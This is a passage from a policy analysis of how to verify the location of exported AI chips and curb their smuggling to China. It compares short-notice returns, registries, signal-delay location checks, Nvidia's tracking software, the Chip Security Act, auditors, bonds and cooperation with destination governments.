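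### Short-notice returns and a chip registry

BIS could check chips without sending an inspector to them. It would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, using an established carrier such as DHL. Staff there would confirm each chip's identity and send it back. A chip that arrived late or not at all would prompt an investigation.

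A chip returned by the deadline was probably in the country when BIS asked for it, though this isn't certain, because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. But a smuggler wouldn't know in advance which chip BIS would request, and would have to get that exact one back from a buyer who may have resold it. A more practical trick would be to relabel another chip with the requested serial number, so the embassy would need equipment to test the chip's cryptographic identity and staff who knew how to use it.

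A single request should expose the 16-chip company if it has sold everything, but would inconvenience it if it is honest. Removing a chip usually means shutting down the server that holds it, so the company would lose half its computing power until somebody reinstalled the chip. BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, but somebody would still have to install it.

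They expect returns to add only a small fraction to the repairs that data centers already make. One study they cite found that a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips needed replacements at a rate of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the cloud company would replace 72 of its 16,000 chips in a normal year. If BIS wants a 95% chance of noticing that 5% are missing, it would have to ask for 59 more, which would nearly double the work. That is more than a small fraction, but it still seems manageable for a company with its own technicians.

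BIS can ask for a random chip only if it has a list to choose from. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, covering reexports as well as shipments from the United States. BIS could use it to see, for example, whether two companies claimed the same chip, or whether a reseller reported selling 400 chips but its customers reported receiving 300.

A registry would be accurate only if chip owners reported honestly. If a front company registered 16 chips under its own name in Kuala Lumpur and then sold them without reporting the sale, the registry would still list them there. The registry would also record how much computing power each owner has, which competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services would want to know. BIS could reduce the risk of a leak by giving auditors only the entries for the company they are checking.

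### Locating a chip by signal delay

The remaining method measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and come back. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald explains that a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal, the chip returns a reply that proves its identity, and the delay rules out locations too far from the server.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after the landmark sent the signal, the round trip was at most 200 km, so the chip is within about 100 km. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal from a Kuala Lumpur landmark to a chip in Shenzhen and back would take at least about 25 milliseconds over fiber. Even a direct radio link, which is faster than fiber, would take almost 17.

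The delay gives only a maximum distance. A chip 5 km away may also take 25 milliseconds to reply if its data center has a poor connection or its traffic takes a long route. A smuggler can easily add delay, but this can only make the chip look as if it might be further away. A virtual private network, which many people use to appear to be in another country, doesn't help a smuggler because it too can only add delay.

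Measurements from several landmarks narrow the location down. A technical memo, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out the steps, building on a 2024 proposal by Brass and Aarne:

1. The operator rents landmark servers, with more of them where many chips go and near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks measure delays to each other, which shows how delay relates to distance on that part of the internet.
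3. The chip's owner sets up its firewall to let the signals through.
4. The chip proves its identity to a landmark.
5. Each nearby landmark measures the delay about 20 times and keeps the shortest result.
6. The system works out the region that fits all the measurements.
7. It repeats the test over hours or days before raising an alarm.

The memo cites research with median location errors under 100 km, including a European test with 80 landmarks. Half the errors are larger than the median, but even an error of several hundred kilometers wouldn't be enough to mistake Shenzhen for Kuala Lumpur. An error that size could matter in northern Vietnam or Taiwan, which are much closer to the Chinese mainland. Accuracy also needs to be tested separately in Southeast Asia, because internet traffic between neighboring cities there may pass through a third country.

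GPS signals often can't get through data center walls, and a smuggler can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The memo suggests an authenticated satellite signal as an extra check for sites near a border, though the owner would have to install an antenna.

A well-funded smuggler has better options than a false GPS signal. One is a fast private fiber line. If the system is calibrated on ordinary internet traffic, a 10-millisecond delay might be taken to mean a distance of at most 600 km, but a chip on a direct line could be up to 1,000 km away with the same delay. That wouldn't be enough to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be near a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. Someone who extracted the chip's key would have no such limit, because a small computer in Kuala Lumpur could then respond in the chip's place. A smuggler could also take over some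 of the landmarks, although the system can tolerate a few false measurements if most are accurate.

False alarms are a problem for honest owners. If one reading in 100 wrongly suggested that a chip might be abroad, daily tests of a million chips would give 10,000 bad readings a day. Requiring three bad readings in a row would cut this to about one alarm a day if the errors were independent. Often they wouldn't be. A damaged cable delays signals to every chip in the building, so it could set off 16,000 alarms at once at the cloud company. An investigator should treat those as one alarm and call the data center.

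This method has the biggest advantage over visits at small companies. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Spread over a million exported chips, the running cost would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, regardless of who owned them. A $5,000 visit costs about $310 per chip at the 16-chip company and 31 cents per chip at the cloud company.

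A small team of data center security experts has demonstrated the method on an H100, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports requiring the method by law. The foundation argues that a firmware update could extend it to chips Nvidia has already exported. The demonstration shows that an H100 can reply correctly, but it did not test the method against an owner trying to cheat.

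### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia was developing its own optional program that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. Nvidia describes it mainly as a tool for managing data centers. The owner installs a small program on each server, which sends data such as the chips' temperature, power use and faults to a service that Nvidia runs.

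The software was optional at first. In early November 2026, Nvidia began to require it from Southeast Asian cloud companies that want to be official partners, a status that gives them preferred access to chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software from all "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies whose business is to rent out AI chips.

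Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement and no list of the chips it covers. Nvidia also hasn't disclosed what happens to a company that doesn't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

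The software's attestation feature works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The software can monitor H100s and H200s but can't verify their identity, even though the independent demonstration used an H100. Most of the prosecuted cases concern H100s, H200s or older chips. Small buyers that don't rent out computing power also seem to fall outside the requirement. Both the 16-chip company in Kuala Lumpur and a shell company at the same address could decline to install the software.

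According to Infobae, Nvidia's monitoring software doesn't share a chip's location with the company or the US government by default, and Nvidia has said that regulators who wanted the location would ask the users. That protects customers' privacy, but it lets a dishonest customer control the evidence. Jacobs assumes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can see if chips turn up in forbidden regions. Even if it can, an owner planning to divert chips wouldn't install the software on them.

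China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a secret way into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies that they could. It has published the code of the program that runs on customers' servers, so outsiders can check what it collects. The program can't change settings or switch off a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, argues that adding them through a software update creates no new hardware vulnerability. Technology trade associations reply that the approach is untested and needs years of review.

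The risk seems to depend on how much the software does. A landmark needs only the chip's identity and response time. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how busy the chips are, which a customer might reasonably want to keep private. A system that slowed down or disabled chips after a failed check would be riskier, because a hacker or a faulty update could shut down a hospital's servers. The memo recommends adding such a feature only after thorough testing.

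The announcement also worries honest companies. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a base in Malaysia, fears that the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he said his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips.

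Knowing where chips are doesn't show who is using them. A cloud company could keep all 16,000 chips in Kuala Lumpur and rent them to a prohibited customer. To detect this, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing each customer receives. The auditor would calculate this by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the time in seconds. One hundred H100s running at 40% of their peak for a month would perform about 10^23 operations. Avellar and Grunewald rate this audit as medium, partly because a customer can split its work among several cloud companies.

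### Can silence be a warning?

A chip can't reply to a landmark until someone installs it and switches it on. Before then, servers may spend weeks in trucks, planes and warehouses, and many of the alleged diversions took place during this period. The relabeled chips in New Jersey, for example, were still in storage. A smuggler can also avoid producing a false location by never connecting the chips to a landmark.

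A chip's failure to report means almost nothing today, because most Nvidia chips don't run the reporting software. It could be informative if every exported chip had to report within 60 days of delivery and a registry showed which chips were due. A server sent from the airport to Shenzhen would then be listed as overdue two months later, even if nobody had seen it leave.

The list would also include honest companies, whose data center might not be ready, whose server might have arrived broken, or who might keep it on an isolated network for security. Suppose again that 30 companies out of 1,000 divert their chips. After 60 days, all 30 are silent, but so are 15% of the 970 honest companies, or about 146, so only 17% of the silent companies are diverters. If BIS sends a reminder and waits another month, and only 2% of the honest companies are still silent, the list shrinks to 49 companies,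 30 of them diverters, which BIS could visit much more easily than all 1,000.

Smugglers could install the servers in Kuala Lumpur, let them report for a few weeks and then ship them elsewhere, so the rules would have to require regular reports. An owner that stopped reporting would have to explain why. The memo proposes that owners also declare when they sell a chip or take it out of service. Smugglers could still invent a fire or a breakdown, but a real fire would normally leave an insurance claim, and a real breakdown would leave a broken chip.

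Keeping servers in Malaysia longer would also cost smugglers money, because they would pay for space and power while the chips lost value. Even a late warning could be faster than current practice. One BIS specialist searched for shipments that were already a year old. A shell company that closes after six months would have closed by then, but it would still exist on day 90.

A chip's failure to report therefore seems to justify an investigation but not a penalty. This signal is most useful for small orders, which nobody would otherwise check.

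### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed shows how useful it can be to simply compare a company's hardware imports with its data center capacity. The firm grew out of a Chinese gaming company and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. US officials noticed that the data centers it had disclosed didn't seem big enough for the hardware it was importing.

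Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 of the roughly 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported, leaving 50,000, or 37%, unaccounted for. An inspector who picked seven serial numbers at random from the import records would have had a 96% chance of choosing at least one chip that wasn't in the catalogue.

A gap isn't proof of diversion. To reconcile the numbers, an auditor would start with the chips imported, add any bought locally, and subtract those that Megaspeed had lawfully resold, returned or scrapped. Some of the remaining chips might be in transit or in a warehouse. The dates matter too, because a count made in the summer can't include chips that arrived in the autumn. If Megaspeed could document the sale of 20,000 chips to another company, the auditor would still need to find the other 30,000 and would also need to visit the buyer.

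Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the company studied all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every unit, according to Infobae. That could well be true, but it would not explain the gap, because Nvidia can count only the units at those sites. In December 2025 Nvidia promised to revisit the data centers, but in November 2026 it declined to say whether it had made new inspections.

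The US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. In June 2025, US officials visited Megaspeed, and Nvidia put it on an internal list of companies it won't sell to. BIS didn't add Megaspeed and six related firms to the public Entity List until 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. During those 17 months, a distributor that screened Megaspeed against the government's lists would have found no match, although Nvidia had already stopped selling to it.

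Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and says media reports about it make claims without verifiable evidence, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*. The US and Singaporean investigations are still open.

On 12 November, before the listing, Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and make a full inventory of its chips, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The firm isn't independent of Megaspeed, but its inventory could still be convincing if it started from Nvidia's list of serial numbers rather than Megaspeed's, authenticated each chip while it was switched on, and included documents for every missing chip.

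## Whether to require more verification, and from whom

The case for requiring more verification rests on four claims:

- Diverted chips matter to the competition between the United States and China.
- Papers can't separate a well-prepared front company from an honest small firm.
- Sellers have little reason to look beyond the papers.
- Independent checks would catch enough diversion to justify their cost.

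Somebody who rejects any one of these should probably oppose a broad new requirement.

### Do diverted chips matter?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power. But the export controls might achieve little even if nobody evaded them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling is only one of the reasons.

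That is a reason not to rely on controls alone, but it doesn't show that several hundred thousand extra chips make no difference. Chinese buyers pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled hardware, which they would be unlikely to do if they could easily manage without it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that lawful sales of Nvidia's H200 help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power, and if that is right, smuggled H200s must help them too.

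Those lawful sales raise a more awkward objection, which is that it may seem odd to send an inspector after two servers in Kuala Lumpur while the government approves far larger sales to China. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have more computing power than all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate.

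So far, though, few if any of these approvals seem to have led to chips reaching China. None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If all 880,000 did arrive, stopping smugglers would matter less, but it would still have some value. Epoch AI's figures imply that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents in total. Keeping out another 10,000 would lower China's computing power by about 0.5% now, and by about 0.35% if the licensed chips had also arrived.

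Smugglers also supply chips that China can't buy lawfully, such as Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s. A licensed sale has a named buyer, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A smuggler will sell to anyone who pays, but the difference in buyers may be smaller than it sounds, because a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues cite found that the approved companies included firms tied to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

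Licensed sales also need monitoring, and Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* points out that the government will need more resources to check whether buyers comply with their licenses. Overall, licensed sales weaken the case for tracking older chips much more than the case for tracking the newest ones.

### Could sellers do this themselves?

Many of the known front companies were as crude as Hao Global, which had an empty office, so a skeptic could reasonably say that BIS should get sellers to do the existing checks properly before it adds new ones.

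Avellar and Grunewald propose something close to this for high-risk sales. A seller would have to identify the buyer's directors, owners and subsidiaries and use software to check them for links to restricted parties. This would probably catch another company like Hao Global, but it wouldn't catch the trading company in Pune, whose papers are identical whether or not its director plans to sell the servers to Shenzhen. Avellar and Grunewald accept that these checks can't serve as monitoring after the sale. Better paper checks should come first because they are cheap, but they would miss the most capable front companies.

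Nvidia and other large suppliers have stronger reasons to investigate further now than in 2024. In March 2026 the Justice Department said that businesses and their employees were "at the forefront of protecting the national security of the United States", which Arnold & Porter's *From Compliance Department to Counterintelligence Function* (2026) interprets as assigning them a duty. Besides requiring its tracking software abroad, Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, according to Martin.

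It's hard to know how much of these measures will last. Nvidia announced the software requirement three days before Jensen Huang testified to a Senate committee. The measures also do little to change the incentives of a distributor that earns $20,000 on a two-server order and doubts that BIS will ever fine it.

### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirement, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when a reporter asked it to confirm Foster's account.

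Foster's recollection matters less now that Nvidia itself offers software for verifying where chips are, since the company would struggle to claim that the task is impossible. It is still fair to object that such verification is untested against dishonest owners.

Nvidia's other main objection is about security. In 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This is a good argument against letting a government switch off chips remotely, but a much weaker one against measuring how long a chip takes to reply. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, the bill that would require them specifies that it cannot be read as mandating kill switches or backdoors.

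A new verification duty would also add to the burden on honest customers, unless BIS let buyers who accept it skip another requirement. Rudometkin, the server seller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance".

### What a site visit costs

Suppose a site visit costs $5,000 and has a 50% chance of exposing a false buyer. One customer orders a single server for $280,000, and another orders 100 for $28 million. The distributor keeps 5% of each sale. The last two rows of the table use the diversion rates from the earlier screening example, in which 3% of all small buyers and 18% of flagged buyers were diverters.

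| | One server, $280,000 | 100 servers, $28 million |
|---|---|---|
| Visit as a share of the order | 1.8% | 0.018% |
| Visit as a share of the distributor's margin | 36% | 0.36% |
| Cost per diverted server found, if 3% of buyers are diverters | $333,000 | $3,300 |
| Cost per diverted server found, if 18% of buyers are diverters | $56,000 | $560 |

Visiting every buyer of a single server would cost more per diverted server found than the server itself costs. Visiting only flagged buyers looks much more cost-effective, and visiting every large buyer is cheap under any of these assumptions. Visits for small orders would be more cost-effective if they also deterred smugglers, and less so if the servers were usually gone before the inspector arrived.

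Small buyers therefore need a cheaper check than routine visits. Visiting a random 5% of them would cost an average of $250 per order. Checking eight chips by signal delay would cost at most about $100 a year, according to the estimate Avellar and Grunewald use.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared physical inspections with signal-delay checks in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. This strongly supports using signal delay as the routine check, though a simulation can't show how well smugglers would learn to evade it. The researchers also say the method has serious limitations and recommend physical inspections for following up leads.

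CSET judged that only these two methods are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It found mail-in inspections insufficiently secure, but Avellar and Grunewald gave their highest effectiveness rating to short-notice returns of randomly chosen chips. CSET's caution seems justified unless the embassy can test each chip's cryptographic identity.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. It isn't law as of 5 December 2026, but it probably will be soon. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, although the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

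Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last of the congressional leaders to agree to put the measure in the final defense package. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century, but it still has to release and pass this one, and the president has to sign it.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has diverted the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the main passages. Eastland's sources say the bill has changed very little since then.

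Commerce would choose which mechanisms count, such as location signals, inspections or companies' own attestations, and that choice may matter more than the Act itself. If Commerce accepted an attestation alone, the Act would add another signed statement to a file that already has several. Requiring location signals would make a company with 16 chips about as easy to check as one with 16,000.

Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which could follow a fixed schedule and give owners time to prepare. Commerce could prevent this by writing regulations that require inspections at random or at very short notice.

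The passages Rehman quotes contain no exemption for small orders, so the rule would cover buyers that Nvidia's own requirement does not. Chip makers would bear most of the direct cost. An honest small buyer would mainly have to connect its servers and keep the location check running.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a market for inspections, in which importers of certain goods would hire private auditors accredited by BIS. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS, and manufacturers could apply for accreditation. BIS would approve the auditor's plan and could penalize an auditor that didn't carry it out. BIS could make an audit a condition of a license, or exempt a shipment from licensing if the importer hired an auditor.

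Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year, or about 0.005% of the chips' cost. BIS would need six to 14 staff to run the program.

Because the target applies to a "randomly chosen chip" and most chips are at large sites, the program could meet it without auditors ever visiting a typical shell company. Suppose 950,000 of the million chips are in 50 large data centers, and 3,125 small companies have 16 each. Auditors make 420 visits in six months. If a visit always exposes missing chips, one visit to each large site is enough to meet the 95% target. The other 370 visits would reach only 12% of the small companies.

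Avoiding this would require either a separate target for small buyers or more money. At $5,000 per visit, visiting all 3,125 small companies once a year would cost $15.6 million. Aarne and Grunewald's figures imply that a million chips cost about $50 billion, so a charge of about 0.03% on every sale would cover the visits. The buyer of one $280,000 server would pay about $90, and the buyer of the $28 million order about $8,800.

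A common fund would also help with the greatest weakness of private audits, which is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports missing chips may lose that customer, and other importers may hear that it is strict. Importers with something to hide will look for a lenient auditor. Even without taking a bribe, an auditor can miss diversion by announcing its visits early, accepting the company's own list of chips and not asking why a server is switched off.

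Existing accreditation schemes prevent only some conflicts of interest. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Approved auditor information* says food exporters can pay the government-approved auditors who inspect them without creating a conflict of interest, but auditors can't be direct employees of the exporter. A US regulation, reproduced on CustomsMobile, doesn't count an auditor as independent if the audited party owns 10% or more of the auditor. Rules like these would exclude an importer's own subsidiary, but not an outside firm that gets most of its income from the importer.

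The best evidence on how to make audits more truthful comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had others re-check their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Smugglers may resist more than factory owners did, but auditors chosen and paid by exporters would have much the same incentives.

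For AI chips, BIS could assign the auditors, pay them from the common fund and supply the serial numbers from sellers' records. It could also repeat 10% of the visits. An auditor that invented 20 reports would have an 88% chance of having at least one re-checked. Every million chips would require 840 visits a year, so BIS would repeat 84 of them, which one officer could do. BIS should probably also bar manufacturers from auditing their own customers, because a manufacturer that finds a diverter loses a sale.

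Auditors also need freedom to follow suspicions. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) argues that easy, scripted audits of every distributor will have no appreciable effect if a small share of bad actors carries out most of the diversion. That is a reason to concentrate audits on risky companies, but some random visits are still necessary because a convincing front company won't look risky.

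### Heavier duties, bonds and rewards

Congress or BIS could also make suppliers bear more of the risk. A Senate subcommittee recommended higher fines and fuller use of the EAR's broad definition of knowledge, according to Secretariat's *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025). This would cost the government little, but a supplier can most easily protect itself by refusing small, new customers. BIS could weaken that incentive by promising not to penalize a seller that paid for an independent check and reported the result honestly.

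Avellar and Grunewald suggest having accredited auditors review the sellers' own checks. Sellers would also have to report any customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year. A careless seller would have a reason to leave some customers out, but BIS could find the gaps by comparing the reports with shipping records, at least for chips shipped from the United States.

With a surety bond, an insurer would promise to pay the government if the buyer couldn't account for its chips, and the buyer would pay the insurer a premium based on that risk. Because the insurer would lose money if it misjudged the buyer, it would have more reason to check closely than an auditor paid a fixed fee.

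The size of the bond would depend on the chance of detection. Suppose a smuggler buys two servers for $400,000 and sells them in China for $600,000. If the chance of detection is 25%, the bond must be $800,000 to wipe out the expected profit of $200,000. At a premium of 2% a year, an honest buyer would pay $16,000 a year. If location checks raised the chance of detection to 80%, a bond of $250,000 would be enough, with an annual premium of $5,000. A bond therefore works much better alongside verification than as a substitute for it. Even then, an insurer might ask a nine-month-old company for the full amount as collateral, which few honest start-ups could provide.

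Rewards for whistleblowers draw on information that inspectors don't have, because freight workers, salespeople and brokers often know where servers are going. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill that the Foundation for American Innovation supports, would pay people who report violations 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects. The largest civil penalty for a two-server order is $800,000, which would bring a reward of $80,000 to $240,000.

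But the government can't collect a fine from a shell company that has spent its money and closed. The rewards would therefore work better against established sellers and server makers than against the smallest fronts, where a minimum payment from public funds would help. Honest small buyers would pay nothing, though some might have to answer false tips from competitors.

### Licensing by country and approved buyers

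Unlike the other options, licensing by destination lets BIS examine a buyer before the servers leave. BIS now requires it for Malaysia and four other countries. But it treats every buyer in a country as a risk, and BIS already has a backlog, so honest Malaysian companies have to wait. A front company can also avoid the requirement by registering in a country it does not cover, such as India.

The government could go further and allow sales only to large operators that it has approved. BIS has tried versions of this. The November rule abolished BIS's approval scheme for individual data centers, as Holland & Knight note, but created a list of approved parties for the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia's monitoring requirement for official partners, described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, works as a private version.

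Inspectors can cover a few dozen approved operators far more easily than thousands of small companies. But size is a poor guide to honesty, and Megaspeed, a very large buyer, might well have been approved before the allegations against it appeared. A hospital or university that couldn't buy two servers would also have to rent computing time from an approved company, even if it wanted to keep patient records on its own machines.

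An exemption for small quantities would help these buyers but also shell companies. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* identified the low-volume exception as one of the few remaining loopholes in the old AI Diffusion Rule, though the exception covered much smaller quantities than before.

Requiring more proof from the buyer is one way to narrow the loophole. A commentary from Fudan University on a US draft with a 1,000-chip tier suggests that customers might have to show a business record from before October 2022 and the source of their funds. Asking for the source of funds seems reasonable, but the date requirement has the same weaknesses as BIS's own incorporation test.

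*Conditional export controls on AI chips*, a report from rebuilding.tech, has a better idea: give easier access to buyers whose chips have security features. Under this approach, small orders would be exempt from the license but not from the location check. A clinic would get its servers without a long wait, while a shell company's chips would still have to report a location in the right country.

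The options compare as follows.

| Option | Who pays first | Who decides | Effect on an honest small buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter supplier duties | Suppliers | Suppliers, under threat of penalties | More questions and more refusals |
| Accredited auditors | Importers, or all buyers through a common fund | Auditors, under BIS supervision | Costly if it pays for its own visit, cheap if everyone shares the cost |
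| Surety bonds | Buyers | Insurers | A premium, and perhaps collateral it can't afford |
| Whistleblower rewards | Violators, through fines | BIS, after a tip | Almost none |
| Mandatory location checks | Chip makers | Commerce Department | Must connect its servers and explain any silence |
| Licensing by destination | Exporters and BIS | BIS | Delay before delivery |
| Approved large operators only | Operators | BIS or Nvidia | Must rent, unless small orders are exempt |

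Of these, mandatory location checks seem to offer the most for small orders, if Commerce doesn't let companies satisfy the Act just by signing a statement. The checks would need inspectors to follow up on alarms, and accredited auditors could make many of the visits. Bonds and approved-buyer lists put the heaviest burden on the honest companies least able to bear it.

### What destination governments can do

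All of these options are harder to carry out abroad. Foreign resellers must obey the EAR, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracking chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. The local government can enter a warehouse, demand bank records and question a landlord without the buyer's permission.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. Smugglers won't apply for a permit, but the rule makes it an offense under Malaysian law to send servers containing these chips to Shenzhen without telling the authorities. Malaysian customs can therefore act without enforcing American law. If Nvidia also disclosed its buyers, as Malaysia's trade minister has asked, officials would know which warehouses to inspect.

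Singapore has offered to facilitate US checks on its territory, where BIS already has an officer. This could solve the access problem, especially if local officials joined the visits. Singapore has also charged people with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about the end user. Because the charge is about the lie, prosecutors don't have to prove a breach of US export rules.

Taiwan may be the most useful partner, because many servers leave from there without appearing in a US export filing. Its customs service has records that BIS lacks. The indictment in Keelung also shows that Taiwan's prosecutors are willing to charge people in an important local industry, including an Nvidia manager.

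These governments have reason to be cautious, since they want investment in data centers and good relations with China, and may resent American inspectors on their soil. The United States could offer them easier trade in return for their help. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* presents location checks as a route to "trusted trade" with partner countries. For example, BIS could drop the license requirement for small orders to Malaysia if chips there reported their location and Malaysian officials visited the companies whose chips stopped reporting. The honest reseller in Kuala Lumpur would then get its two servers sooner.
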